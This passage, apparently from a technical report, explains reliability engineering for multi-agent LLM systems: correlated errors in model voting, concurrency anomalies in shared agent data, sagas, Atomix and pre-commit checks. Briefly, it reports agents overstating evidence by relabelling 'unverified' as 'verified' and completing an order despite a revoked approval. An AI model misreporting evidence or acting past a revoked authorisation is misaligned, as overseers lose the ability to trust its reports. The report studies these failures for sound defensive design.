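Tunctürk and colleagues tested voting on a task with an official answer. Their system finds the European Chemicals Agency's web page for a substance and returns the hazard statements listed there, such as a warning that the substance is flammable. They tested only the last agent, which reads images of the page. Three models each read the pages of nine substances ten times, for a total of 270 calls. The vote kept each hazard statement that at least two models reported. Server errors removed three of the calls to Gemini, one of the three models.

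No model failed on the two substances with a single hazard statement. The table shows the results for the other seven, and estimates for a mix in which 80% of substances have several statements.

| System | Failures on substances with several statements | Estimated failure rate | Estimated chance of ten correct results in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 | 0.05–3.6% | 69–99.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 69 | 8.2–12.6% | 26–42% |
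| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 | 33.9–37.7% | 0.9–1.6% |
| Vote, predicted from the three models | – | 3.6–6.2% | 53–70% |
| Vote, estimated from its own results | 1 of 70 | 1.2–5.0% | 60–89% |

The method combines the test results with an initial assumption about how reliable such agents are. Each range shows how much the estimate changes across 32 versions of that assumption, so it is not a confidence interval.

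The vote corrected 36 of the 37 failures by individual models. It missed the other when a server error removed Gemini's answer about acetone. The rule then required the remaining two models to agree, and Qwen had left out a statement. The counter includes this fallback, but the reliability model did not.

Voting didn't clearly beat GPT-5-mini because that model never failed, and two weaker models can outvote a strong one. If Gemini and Qwen failed independently, both would fail in about 4.3% (10% × 43%) of the runs on substances with several statements, or about three runs in 70. The two never failed in the same run, so the predicted range for the vote is worse than the range estimated from the vote's own results.

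The 70 runs are weaker evidence than 70 independent trials would be, because the failures cluster by substance. Qwen's 30 failures came from three substances that it got wrong every time, and all seven of Gemini's came from one. Counted by substance, GPT-5-mini failed on none of the seven, Gemini on one and Qwen on three. The ranges for the estimated failure rates then widen to 0.4–34% for GPT-5-mini and 5–41% for the vote, so the study cannot show which is better. The researchers also did not choose the nine substances at random, and the models may have recalled some of the public classifications instead of reading them from the page.

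Even so, comparing the vote with the best model understates the benefit of voting to a buyer who has not yet tested which model is best. Someone who picked Qwen because it runs cheaply on local hardware would have had failures in 43% of these runs, and the vote would have prevented nearly all of them. But Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that if the counter failed 5% of the time, the vote would be little better than Gemini alone.

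### How often different models make the same error

Larger studies give strong evidence that language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

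Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of votes. If n agents have an average error correlation of ρ, this number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Likewise, according to a proposition in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026), adding agents alone doesn't make a majority increasingly reliable as long as the correlation stays above zero.

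When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 99.99% of the time when they agreed. The task may explain part of the gap. The correct answer was defined as the one most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed. A model that disagrees with the majority on such a sentence is not necessarily wrong.

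In the most recent measurements, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026) asked models which of two responses was better. The table shows their results for 400 pairs.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
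| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models come from three companies, yet they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. If two judges each err on 8% of the pairs, both would err on about 0.6% of them if their errors were independent, but on about 5% at 7.7 times that rate. The effective number of votes doesn't predict which panel is most accurate. The mixed panel had the highest effective number, but its weaker members made it less accurate than the three leading models. On a second set of questions, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel was the most accurate.

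Shared errors can also make a majority vote less accurate than the best model in the group. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed on a legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4%, but voting provided no way to tell which model was right.

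### When diversity helps

Using different models helps a majority vote when their errors differ and their accuracy is similar. Which companies made the models is a poor guide to this. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models by how well a compression program could use one model's text to shorten another's. After adjusting for the characters each model used, they took the remaining difference as a sign that the models produce text in different ways. On ten benchmarks, pairs that differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers. Excess agreement on wrong answers was about half as high in the most different pairs as in the most similar. The study compared pairs and didn't test whether choosing models that differ more improves a vote.

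A buyer can measure shared errors more directly by testing the candidate models on a few hundred old invoices with known answers. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set like this to estimate accuracy, find shared mistakes and choose the voting rule before applying it to new cases.

Different prompts seem to help much less. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that telling voters to use different strategies, such as working backwards, didn't improve voting in competition mathematics. Kohli's nine judges were still worth about two votes after changes to the prompt and temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Patel and colleagues, by contrast, report that varying the temperature cut the error correlation from 0.42 to 0.18. Varying the temperature might work for occasional slips, which a second attempt can avoid, but not for a misconception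 that the model repeats every time.

Giving approvers different sources can help even when they all run the same model. Suppose one approver reads the invoice, another checks the account in the buyer's supplier register, and a third asks the freight company whether it delivered the goods. A forged delivery note would deceive none of them unless someone had copied its contents into one of the records they consult. But these approvers are answering different questions, so the buyer should require all three checks to pass. Under a two-out-of-three rule, the approvers who found a matching order and a genuine delivery could outvote the one who found the wrong account.

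Replicas also can't correct an error that they all received from an earlier step. Suppose one agent reads the account number from the invoice and passes it to three approvers, who see only that agent's summary. If the first agent is wrong 2% of the time and the approvers' vote fails 2.8% of the time, the whole process fails in about 4.7% of cases. Even with perfect approvers, it would fail in 2% of cases. Tunctürk and colleagues' experiment has this limit, because all three models read the same saved page. If the first agent in their system had found the page for the wrong substance, the three models would have agreed on a wrong answer even if they had read the page correctly.

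MAKER avoids part of this problem by voting at every step, including the steps that produce the inputs for later ones. The buyer could similarly have several agents read the account number from the original invoice and vote on it before any approver sees it. This would catch an occasional misreading, but not a false account number printed on the invoice.

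## Several agents changing the same data

Unlike the voting agents, which only returned answers, agents that update shared records can interfere with one another even when each reasons correctly. Suppose the buyer's agent reads a delivery date, spends two minutes writing a payment schedule based on it, and saves the schedule. If another agent changes the date in the meantime, the saved schedule is wrong and the system reports no error.

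Ordinary software has the same problem, but usually for only a few milliseconds at a time. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, points out that an agent's gap between reading and writing can last from seconds to minutes, because a model generates its output in between. If other agents change a record at random about once every ten minutes, the chance of a change is about one in 60,000 during a 10-millisecond gap and about 18% during a two-minute gap. Locking the record for the whole gap would prevent such changes, but other agents that need it would have to wait.

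### Lost updates and write skew

In a lost update, one agent overwrites another's work without noticing:

1. Agents A and B both read version 7 of a supply contract.
2. A adds a clause about late delivery and saves the whole document.
3. B corrects the price in its own copy of version 7 and saves the whole document.

The contract now has the right price but no delivery clause. If the agents had worked one after the other, it would have both.

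In write skew, two agents read the same data and then change different records, and their changes together break a rule that either change alone would have kept. Suppose at least one of two reviewers must stay on duty for urgent payments. Each reads both duty records, sees that the other is on duty, and concludes that it can leave. Both then change their own records to "off duty". Each decision was reasonable given what the reviewer had read, but now nobody is on duty. A check that looks only for two writes to the same record would miss this.

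### Three ordering rules

A transaction is a group of reads and writes that a database treats as one unit. Three common rules limit how transactions or individual changes may interact:

- **Serializability** requires the same outcome as running the transactions one at a time in some order.
- **Snapshot isolation** gives each transaction a fixed view of the data from the moment it began. The transaction can save its changes only if no overlapping transaction has already changed a record it wants to write.
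- **Causal consistency** requires that if one change could have influenced another, any agent that sees the second also sees the first. Agents may see unrelated changes in different orders.

| Rule | Lost update | Write skew | Seeing a notice but not the change it announces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serializability | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented within one transaction |
| Snapshot isolation | Prevented | Possible | Prevented within one transaction |
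| Causal consistency | Possible | Possible | Prevented |

Under serializability, the second reviewer to act sees that the first has left, and stays. Snapshot isolation lets both leave because they write to different records. Causal consistency does not prevent either error, because neither agent's change influenced the other's. It does ensure that an agent that sees the notice "new bank details are in the register" won't then find the old account there.

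The first two rules apply only within a transaction. If an agent's software reads the contract in one transaction and saves it two minutes later in another, even a serializable database can lose the delivery clause, because it treats B's save as a new transaction that read nothing.

### Checking versions before writing

Version checking covers the whole gap without a long lock:

1. Every record has a version number, and the agent's software notes the number of each record the agent reads.
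2. The model works while other agents continue to use the data.
3. The agent submits its change with the list of version numbers.
4. The database briefly blocks other writes and compares the list with the current numbers.
5. If they all match, the database saves the change and raises the version number of the changed record. Otherwise it rejects the change, and the agent has to read the data and do the work again.

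In the contract example, A's save raises the version from 7 to 8. B then submits its change with the number 7, and the database rejects it. The same check prevents the write skew. If the first reviewer's sign-off raises its duty record from version 3 to 4, the second reviewer's list still has version 3 for that record, so the database rejects the second sign-off. When the second reviewer reads the records again, it sees that it must stay on duty. If the database compared only the version of the record that an agent wants to change, it would prevent the lost update but not the write skew.

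The database must compare and save in one indivisible step. Otherwise two agents could both pass the comparison before either had saved anything.

### When the network splits

These checks are harder when a company keeps copies of its data in several places. Eric Brewer proposed the CAP theorem in 2000, and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved it in 2002. By this theorem, no system can guarantee both consistency and availability if network failures can cut some copies off from others. Consistency here means that every read returns the latest completed write, as if there were only one copy. Availability means that every request to a working copy eventually gets an answer.

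Suppose the buyer keeps copies of its list of used approvals in London and Singapore, and the link between them fails. London marks an approval as used, and then Singapore receives a request to use the same one. Because the link is down, Singapore has the same information it would have if London had done nothing. If it answers, it will treat the approval as unused, and the buyer may pay $10,000 twice. If it waits for the link to return, the system is consistent but not available.

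The buyer can choose differently for different kinds of data. For approvals, refusing requests is usually better than paying twice. If a split isolates one of three copies, that copy stops and the other two can continue, because only one side can hold a majority. For meeting notes, both sides could keep working under causal consistency and merge their changes later.

### What the Verus proofs establish

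Khan's system applies these ideas to agents that share one data store. The paper identifies five anomalies:

- **Stale generation:** an agent writes after another agent has changed something it read.
- **Phantom tool:** an agent plans to use a tool that somebody removes before the call.
- **Causal cascade:** an agent's work remains in place after the system has cancelled the work it relied on.
- **Tool-effect reordering:** several tool calls take effect in a different order from the one the agent intended.
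- **Split view:** two agents read different values from different copies of the data.

For stale generation, suppose agent i reads a record at time rᵢ and writes its result at time wᵢ, while agent j changes the record at time wⱼ. The anomaly occurs if

rᵢ < wⱼ < wᵢ

and the value that i read differs from the one j wrote. Both earlier examples fit this definition. B read the contract before A's save and wrote afterwards, and the second reviewer read the duty records before the first signed off. Preventing stale generation therefore prevents both errors.

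Khan used Verus, a tool that checks Rust programs against mathematical specifications. One group of proofs covers software that checks a record of an execution for anomalies. The software reports stale generation, phantom tools or reordering exactly when the record contains that anomaly. The cascade detector is less precise, because it also reports harmless reads of values that no logged operation wrote.

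Other proofs show that a design that locks records and a strict version-checking design can never reach a state with stale generation. A looser design doesn't check steps that write nothing, so it has this guarantee only if every step writes something. Khan also proved that the steps of the Rust programs match those of the mathematical models. Separate programs prevent cascades, reordering and phantom tools, but Khan has tested only the one that prevents cascades on sessions with real language models.

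The proofs contain no skipped steps, but Khan warns that they rest on assumptions. Verus, its solver and its standard library must be correct, and Rust's locks must let in only one program at a time. The translation from text to mathematical values must also give different identifiers different numbers. The proofs about stale generation further assume a single data store and logs that reflect what happened. If a read is missing from the log, even a perfect detector can't identify it as stale. The proofs also don't show that agents eventually finish their work.

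### Stale reads in practice

Khan tested three tasks with GPT-4o, running 100 sessions for each combination of task and method. The table shows the share of sessions with stale generation. The version-checking column is for the looser design, which Khan calls snapshot isolation even though it also checks the records an agent has read.

| Task | No protection | Locking | Version checking |
|---|---|---|---|
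| An editor and a reviewer share a document | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| A planner finishes before an executor starts | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Three agents handle a support ticket | 33% | 0% | 3% |

The first task makes stale generation inevitable, and the second is designed to avoid it, so neither shows how common it is. In the ticket task, the remaining 3% came from agents that read an outdated ticket and passed on a judgement without writing anything.

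Both methods satisfied the safety property by preventing stale writes. In the editing task, however, they discarded the reviewer's contribution in every session, so the task did not get done.

Locking raised the cost of the ticket task by 62% with GPT-4o and 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Version checking didn't clearly raise the cost in this comparison, though it used about 8% more tokens on one task in a smaller paired test. Khan attributes the main cost figures to the strict design but says elsewhere that the pilot didn't include that design. In a separate test with many conflicts, each rejected attempt required about one extra generation.

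Some stale reads don't affect what an agent does. When Khan gave the agents the current value instead of the outdated one, the reviewer changed its decision in all 43 cases, the engineer working on the ticket in 18 of 33, and the editor in none of 100. Rejecting every write based on a stale read would therefore often make an editor repeat work for no benefit.

Similar errors occur in published software. In deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, a to-do list disappeared at the end of a run because a later step overwrote it with an empty value. Khan also asked four agents to add notes to a shared memory block in Letta, a system for agents with long-term memory. Over six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions disappeared. Khan doesn't count these losses as stale generation, because Letta shows each agent the current block whenever it generates text. The distinction is doubtful, since an addition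 can disappear only if a later write started from a version without it.

Khan also found tool-effect reordering in LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents. GPT-4o-mini requested up to five database setup steps in the correct order, but LangGraph ran them at the same time. With simulated delays, they finished in the wrong order in 22 of 30 turns. In some runs, the software sent live traffic to a database that did not exist yet. The transcript still listed the results in the intended order, so a developer reading it would not have noticed the problem. Running the steps one after another removed the error.

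### A doubtful figure for how common these errors are

Khan (2026) claims in *S-Bus* that consistency errors cause 23–31% of failures in LangGraph, citing *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025). But the figure doesn't fit that study, which examined seven frameworks on more than 200 tasks. LangGraph is not among the seven in the study's public data, so those data can't show how often consistency errors make it fail. Khan also describes the tasks as 200 production traces.

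Khan's later paper also undermines the claim. In it, Khan acknowledges that none of the 14 kinds of failure that Cemri and colleagues identified corresponds directly to the paper's own anomalies. Khan also ran the detector on their public data and found no stale generation in the 600 of 1,242 traces that the software could convert. Most of the systems in that dataset coordinate through messages rather than by editing shared records, so the result is only weak evidence about systems that do share records.

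In scenarios modelled on public programming guides, stale generation occurred in 90 of 100 sessions with a shared workspace and in none of 500 without one. Nobody has measured the rate in production. The buyer would learn more about its own risk by checking which records can be edited by several of its agents at the same time.

### Reconstructing what an agent has read

Version checking needs a complete list of the records behind each change, but an LLM agent can't reliably say what influenced its answer. S-Bus, software that sits between agents and their shared data, builds this list by logging the version of every record an agent fetches. When the agent tries to write, S-Bus compares each logged version with the current one.

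For example, two agents read that a software project uses the PostgreSQL database. While they write code for it, a third agent switches the project to SQLite. The first two agents write to separate files, so neither overwrites the other's work, but without protection both files would describe the wrong database. S-Bus rejects both writes, and the agents read the new setting and try again.

In tests where four agents designed data systems, none of the 638 writes that S-Bus checked and accepted relied on an outdated logged record. With rejection switched off, 590 of 639 writes did. PostgreSQL and Redis, another established database, also accepted no stale writes when Khan connected them to the same kind of workload. Existing databases can already do the checking, so S-Bus's main contribution is the automatic list of reads.

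The list is incomplete when an agent uses information without fetching it. Suppose the scheduling agent learns the delivery date from a colleague's message. S-Bus has no record of that read, so if the date changes, it will still accept the outdated schedule. Write skew can also return this way if a reviewer learns from a message that its colleague is on duty. The theorem still holds in both cases because it covers only logged reads.

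In one of Khan's experiments, 73.9% of agents' references to shared records had no matching fetch in the same step. Many of these references were to records that the agent had fetched earlier, and S-Bus keeps those versions in its log. Over a whole session, the log covered 99.8% of the records that agents reported using.

Khan reduces the 99.8% figure to less than 70% because agents claim to use more records than they do. This correction seems mistaken, because false claims don't reduce the share of real reads that appear in the log. Reads that agents fail to report might reduce it, but the 99.8% figure leaves those out.

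A log entry also doesn't show that an agent used the version it fetched. In one test, added software fetched a newer version after the model had written its answer, but didn't prompt the model to revise the answer. This fetch brought the log up to date, so S-Bus accepted the answer, and the final data were as corrupt as they were without protection.

Even with complete logs, agents may have to retry many times. When 16 agents competed to write to one record, 85.6% of attempts failed. If attempts were independent, an agent would have about a 54% chance of succeeding within five attempts and would need about 20 for a 95% chance. Khan gives 47% for five attempts, which is close to the 46% chance that all five fail.

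### When the data are right and the action is wrong

Storing data correctly doesn't ensure that an agent acts on it, as with the procurement agent that completed an order despite a revoked approval. Yu and colleagues write that after the revocation is recorded, the agent must still receive it, take it into account and cancel the order, and the cancellation must remain in effect until the deadline. An ordering rule for the data cannot ensure any of these later steps. In another of their examples, two executions record the same repair to a server's encryption settings, but in one of them somebody later reverses the repair.

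*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) warns that a summary written months ago can override new evidence if the agent's memory search ranks the summary higher.

Many violations do not involve outdated data. Of the 43 executions in which Yu and colleagues' annotators found a violated duty, 29 contained an unsupported assumption. In eight, an agent overstated the status of evidence, for example by changing "unverified" to "verified". Another 29 of the 360 executions could not be judged from their logs. Yu and colleagues treat such cases as undetermined, because a missing cancellation in an incomplete log does not prove that the agent failed to cancel.

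Their system, CAVERT, uses a language model to extract evidence from logs and fixed rules to reach a verdict. It judged 87.1% of 720 executions correctly, compared with 80.6% for a language model that received the duties but not the fixed rules. CAVERT can also block an order that relies on a replaced approval and make the agent read the current one before trying again. This works only before the order takes effect, and after that the buyer needs compensation.

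Rereading doesn't guarantee that the agent will obey what it reads, so the payment gate still has to check for revoked approvals itself.

### Valid records with incompatible plans

Records can satisfy every version check and still contradict one another. In 180 trials of S-Bus, several agents wrote plans into a single shared record. A language model judged the result contradictory in every trial with protection against stale reads and in 85.6% of trials without it. Without protection, agents overwrote some of the conflicting plans, whereas S-Bus preserved them all. When each agent had its own record, the combined plans were coherent in all 600 trials, whether the agents had read current or outdated data. Preventing stale reads did not make the plans more coherent in either setting.

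Suppose one agent records "pay invoice 417 on Friday" and another records "hold all payments to this supplier until the missing goods arrive". Both records are current, and neither agent overwrote anything. Serializability doesn't prevent this conflict, because it preserves a rule only if each transaction would preserve it when run alone. An agent that schedules a payment without checking for a hold can break the rule against paying a supplier on hold, even when no other agent is active.

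The buyer can prevent this conflict by storing the hold as a yes-or-no field and making the database refuse to schedule a payment while the hold is active. If the agents write their plans as free text, someone still has to judge whether the plans agree, which is as hard here as it was for consensus. Even with a yes-or-no field, both changes can go through if one agent sets the hold while another schedules the payment, because each may read the data before the other's change is made. To prevent this problem, called write skew, the database must check both records in the same transaction, under serializability.

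## Recovering from failed or unwanted actions

A database can reject agents' conflicting changes because it controls the records, but paying an invoice also involves services outside the database. Suppose the buyer's agent reserves $10,000 in the budget, books a lorry to collect the goods, emails the supplier to say the money is coming and orders the transfer. If the bank then refuses the transfer, the buyer still has $10,000 reserved, a lorry booked and a supplier expecting money.

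A transaction is atomic if either all of its steps take effect or none do. A database achieves this for its own records by keeping changes provisional until the transaction commits and discarding them if it aborts. Most banks and mail servers don't offer outsiders a provisional stage, so the software around the agent needs another way to handle a task that fails halfway.

### Why restoring an agent's memory does not recall an email

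A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's state, such as its conversation, plan and working files. After a crash, the software loads the latest checkpoint and continues from there. But loading a checkpoint doesn't undo emails the agent has already sent. If the agent emailed a supplier after the last checkpoint, the restored agent has no record of the email and may send it again.

A lost reply causes a similar problem even when nothing crashes. If the bank makes the transfer but its confirmation never arrives, the buyer's software cannot determine whether the payment went through. Retrying could pay the supplier twice, and giving up could leave the invoice unpaid.

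An idempotency key prevents a retry from causing a second payment, if the bank supports it. The software attaches a unique key to the payment request and uses the same key for every retry. When the bank receives a key it has already processed, it returns the earlier result instead of paying again. The software has to store the key before it sends the first request, since a restored agent that generates a new key would trigger a second payment. The key does not prevent or reverse a payment that the buyer should never have made.

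### Sagas and compensation

In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, a way to organise long tasks whose steps cannot all stay provisional until the end. Each step, T₁ to Tₙ, becomes final on its own and has a compensation, C₁ to Cₙ. If step Tⱼ fails, the software runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order, from Cⱼ₋₁ back to C₁.

Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply sagas to teams of LLM agents. In their main example, the agents book a trip:

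1. a flight from San Francisco to Berlin;
2. a hotel in Berlin;
3. a train to Cologne;
4. a hotel in Cologne;
5. a flight back to San Francisco.

If the Cologne hotel is full, the saga cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the flight. SagaLLM stores the booking numbers and cancellation terms needed for this outside the agents' conversations, so a long exchange cannot push them out of a model's context. It also records which bookings depend on which, so the agents can replan only the affected part of the trip after the cancellations.

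A failed saga does not always return the system to its original state, contrary to what Chang and Geng write. In their own example, the airline charges a cancellation fee, so the traveller loses that money. A compensation can also fail, for example because the hotel's cancellation deadline has passed. An email has no real compensation, because the sender can only follow it with a correction.

### Bufferable, reversible and irreversible actions

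How a system should handle an action depends on whether software can delay it and whether anyone can undo it. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents' actions into three main classes by these two criteria.

| Class | Example | Before the transaction commits | If it aborts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bufferable | Writing a local file | The software stores the change without applying it | The software discards the change |
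| Reversible, sometimes at a cost | Reserving a hotel room | The action happens at once | The software cancels it, perhaps for a fee |
| Irreversible | Sending an email | The software holds the action back | The action never happens |

Whether an action can be reversed depends on the service and sometimes on when the reversal is attempted. For example, a bank may let a buyer cancel a transfer only until that evening. If software still treats the transfer as reversible after that, its compensating action, the cancellation, will fail.

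An agent also needs a response when the software delays its action. For an irreversible action, Atomix returns a message that the action is queued, and the agent continues. This works for a confirmation email, but it would not work for a request whose answer determines the agent's next step.

### How Atomix completes a travel booking

Atomix is software that sits between agents and their tools. Mohammadi and colleagues first published it in February 2026, and the results here come from their May revision. Their example is an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then emails a confirmation.

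1. **Record.** Atomix opens a transaction and gives it an epoch, a number that fixes its place in the order of work. For each tool call, it records what the agent read and what the call may change. The three reservations happen immediately, and Atomix holds back the email.
2. **Close.** When every call has returned or stopped, the orchestrator, the program that runs the agents, closes the transaction. From then on, Atomix accepts no new reads or actions in it.
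3. **Wait.** Other agents may have started earlier work on the same reservations. Atomix waits until that work has finished.
4. **Commit or abort.** If Atomix commits the transaction, it accepts the reservations as final and sends the email. If the transaction aborts, for example because the flight reservation failed, Atomix cancels the completed reservations in reverse order and discards the email.

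The waiting step follows a precise rule. Each resource r, such as a particular hotel reservation, has a frontier. The orchestrator may move the frontier to a number e only after all work on r with an epoch below e has finished. A closed transaction T can commit only if

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T read or may change,

where e(T) is the highest epoch recorded in T.

Suppose the trip has epoch 12, and another agent began changing the same hotel reservation at epoch 9. The hotel's frontier cannot pass 9 until that change commits or aborts, so the trip waits. Once no earlier work on the hotel remains, the orchestrator can move the frontier to 12. The trip doesn't have to wait for work on unrelated hotels, because each resource has its own frontier.

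Atomix then checks the versions of the data the agent read. If the earlier change altered the hotel reservation, Atomix aborts the trip and tries again. A developer can also add a final check of the transaction's contents.

### What the tests of Atomix found

Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on the retail tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. Each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, so a task with ten calls would have a 97% chance of at least one. This fault rate is far higher than in most real systems. A run counted as a clean success only if the agent completed the task and left no duplicate actions or unfinished compensations.

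Atomix achieved this in 57% of 30 runs. Checkpoint replay, which restores the saved state and repeats the work, achieved it in 53%. That is a difference of one run, so the two are statistically tied. They were also tied in a test of 114 runs with 10% faults, at 59% and 54%. The other six methods, including a saga, succeeded in 0 to 7% of runs at the higher fault rate. The researchers wrote their own simplified versions of all the rival methods, so these figures do not measure the commercial products that use similar ideas.

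Most of the benefit came from handling lost replies. When every fault was a lost reply and 10% of calls had one, Atomix succeeded in 63% of runs and an unprotected agent in 30%. When the only faults were duplicate deliveries of a request, the unprotected agent did slightly better, with 73% to Atomix's 67%, though 30 runs are too few to establish a difference. The gap was also narrower when faults came in bursts, with 67% for Atomix and 60% for the unprotected agent.

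The differences between the methods are clearer with emails. The researchers created 500 cases in which the transaction should not commit, so its email should not be sent. The five causes were a failed tool, a timeout, an outdated read, a veto by the final check, and an alternative plan that the system had tried and rejected.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Reserving first and confirming later | 0 |
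| Locks with a log and rollback | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| Saga | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |

In 500 further cases where the email was valid, every method sent it, so Atomix didn't reach zero by blocking everything. The zero result suggests a failure rate below about 0.7% for the causes tested. Two other methods did equally well because they also held the email back. Mohammadi and colleagues claim that Atomix takes less effort than these two, since each tool needs about 17 lines of code in Atomix and 30 to 50 in the others.

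An "invalid" email here means one whose transaction should have aborted. Atomix doesn't check whether the text is true or the recipient is right. In a separate test of 22 transactions with invalid content, it committed all 22. With an added final check for such content, it committed none.

### What has to work for the guarantee to hold

Atomix's guarantee depends on three assumptions: every action passes through Atomix, developers have described every tool correctly, and the orchestrator moves the frontiers only when the rule allows.

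The first is complete mediation. If the agent can run a script that contacts the mail server directly, Atomix has nothing to hold back.

The second assumption covers each action's class, the resources it touches, its idempotency key and its compensation. When the researchers gave the email the wrong class, 300 of the 500 invalid emails went out. In another test, they described the affected resources too narrowly, and conflicting changes broke the rules for the data in 66 of 200 runs. Describing them too broadly did not harm the data, because it only makes more transactions wait than necessary in Atomix. A developer who is unsure which records a tool changes is therefore safer listing too many than too few.

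When the orchestrator moved the frontier too early, transactions committed in the wrong order in all 200 runs. When it never moved the frontier, all 200 runs waited indefinitely, which preserves the safety property but violates liveness. An agent that hangs has the same effect until the orchestrator stops waiting for it.

The prototype runs as a single program on one computer. Mohammadi and colleagues killed it 50 times at each of four points in its work. No action happened twice, but in the 100 runs killed before the action, it never happened. They do not claim that a version spread over several machines would survive crashes the same way.

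### Why several irreversible actions cannot be all-or-nothing

Suppose the invoice requires payments of $6,000 to the supplier and $4,000 to a freight company, through two different banks, and the buyer wants both payments or neither. A bank cannot get money back once it has sent it, so the first payment becomes final while the second is still uncertain. If the second bank then refuses, only one payment has been made.

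Changing the order of the payments only changes which one may go through without the other. Sending both requests at once doesn't help, since each bank decides independently and one may accept while the other refuses. Asking both banks beforehand whether they would accept doesn't rule this out, because an account can close between the answer and the payment. Holding the payments back until the end, as Atomix does, removes many earlier causes of failure, but one bank can still refuse its payment when the other accepts.

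The banks would have to cooperate. In two-phase commit, each bank first sets the money aside and promises to pay if asked, after which it may not refuse. The buyer's software tells the banks to pay only after both have promised. Most public services don't offer such a promise. Two-phase commit also has a drawback, because a bank that has promised must keep the money set aside if the buyer's software stops responding before it sends the final instruction.

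Without that cooperation, Atomix releases irreversible actions one after another. If one keeps failing, Atomix stops after a limited number of retries and records which actions happened and which did not, and a person has to deal with the rest. A buyer with only one irreversible action can put it last. Then, if the bank clearly refuses the transfer, the software can still cancel the lorry and release the budget.

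### What other people saw before the cancellation

Compensation also cannot change what people did while an action was in effect. Suppose the agent reserves the last room in a hotel and cancels the reservation ten minutes later. Another traveller may have seen that the hotel was full and booked elsewhere, in which case the hotel has lost a guest even though the room is free again. In the invoice case, the buyer's agent might mark an invoice as paid in a shared ledger, and the supplier might ship the goods before the agent reverses the entry.

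Mohammadi and colleagues state this limit explicitly. Other transactions that go through Atomix wait for the earlier one to finish, so they do not act on a reservation that may disappear, but the hotel and its other customers see the reservation immediately. Chang and Geng describe serializability as a requirement, but they also say that SagaLLM relaxes strict isolation. SagaLLM has to do this because each step of a saga becomes final and visible before the whole saga has succeeded.

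Delaying actions until the end of the transaction prevents others from seeing results that are later undone. But if the agent waited until then to reserve the hotel room, somebody else might take it first.

### Who judges whether the result is right

Before an action becomes final, a buyer wants to know much more than whether it is in the right order. An email can be sent in the right order and still state the wrong amount. SagaLLM and three other designs check more than Atomix does on its own. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines where information came from and where it is going. *Kairos*, the monitor outside the agent's environment, combines fixed rules with a model or a person. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) proposes ACID-Agent, a data-analysis agent that uses a model's confidence as evidence.

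| System | Main checks before commit | Does a model judge the meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | Earlier work has finished and the data are current | Only if a developer adds such a check |
| SagaLLM | Format, constraints, timing and reasoning | Yes, separate LLM agents do |
| Cordon | Origin of the data, authority and policy | No, it applies rules to recorded facts |
| *Kairos* | Origin of the data and permitted destinations | Only for actions that the rules leave open |
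| ACID-Agent | Errors, model confidence and a model's review | Yes |

SagaLLM uses separate validators to check for constraints that an LLM has lost track of in a long conversation. In one planning problem, the instructions said that a family had to be home for dinner at six, that someone had to watch the oven, and that the drive to the airport took an hour. After one traveller's flight was delayed, Claude 3.7 produced a new plan that left the oven unattended, allowed half an hour for the drive and moved dinner to half past six. SagaLLM gives such checks to two agents with very short contexts, one for travel and one for food, so that each has fewer facts to keep track of.

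Chang and Geng also justify separate validators with Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern what formal systems can prove. This argument is weak because the theorems do not explain why a model overlooks an oven, and if they applied to language models, they would apply to the validators too. The validators may still catch many errors, although common-cause failures can affect both them and the planner.

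Cordon takes the opposite approach. It makes file changes in a separate copy and holds outgoing messages in an outbox until it has checked them. For example, an agent investigating a server failure might read a log containing a secret access key, summarise the log and use the summary to write a message to colleagues. Each step looks normal, but the message may reveal the key. Cordon records that the message came from the summary and the summary from the log, then checks the whole chain against the agent's authority and the company's policy before releasing anything.

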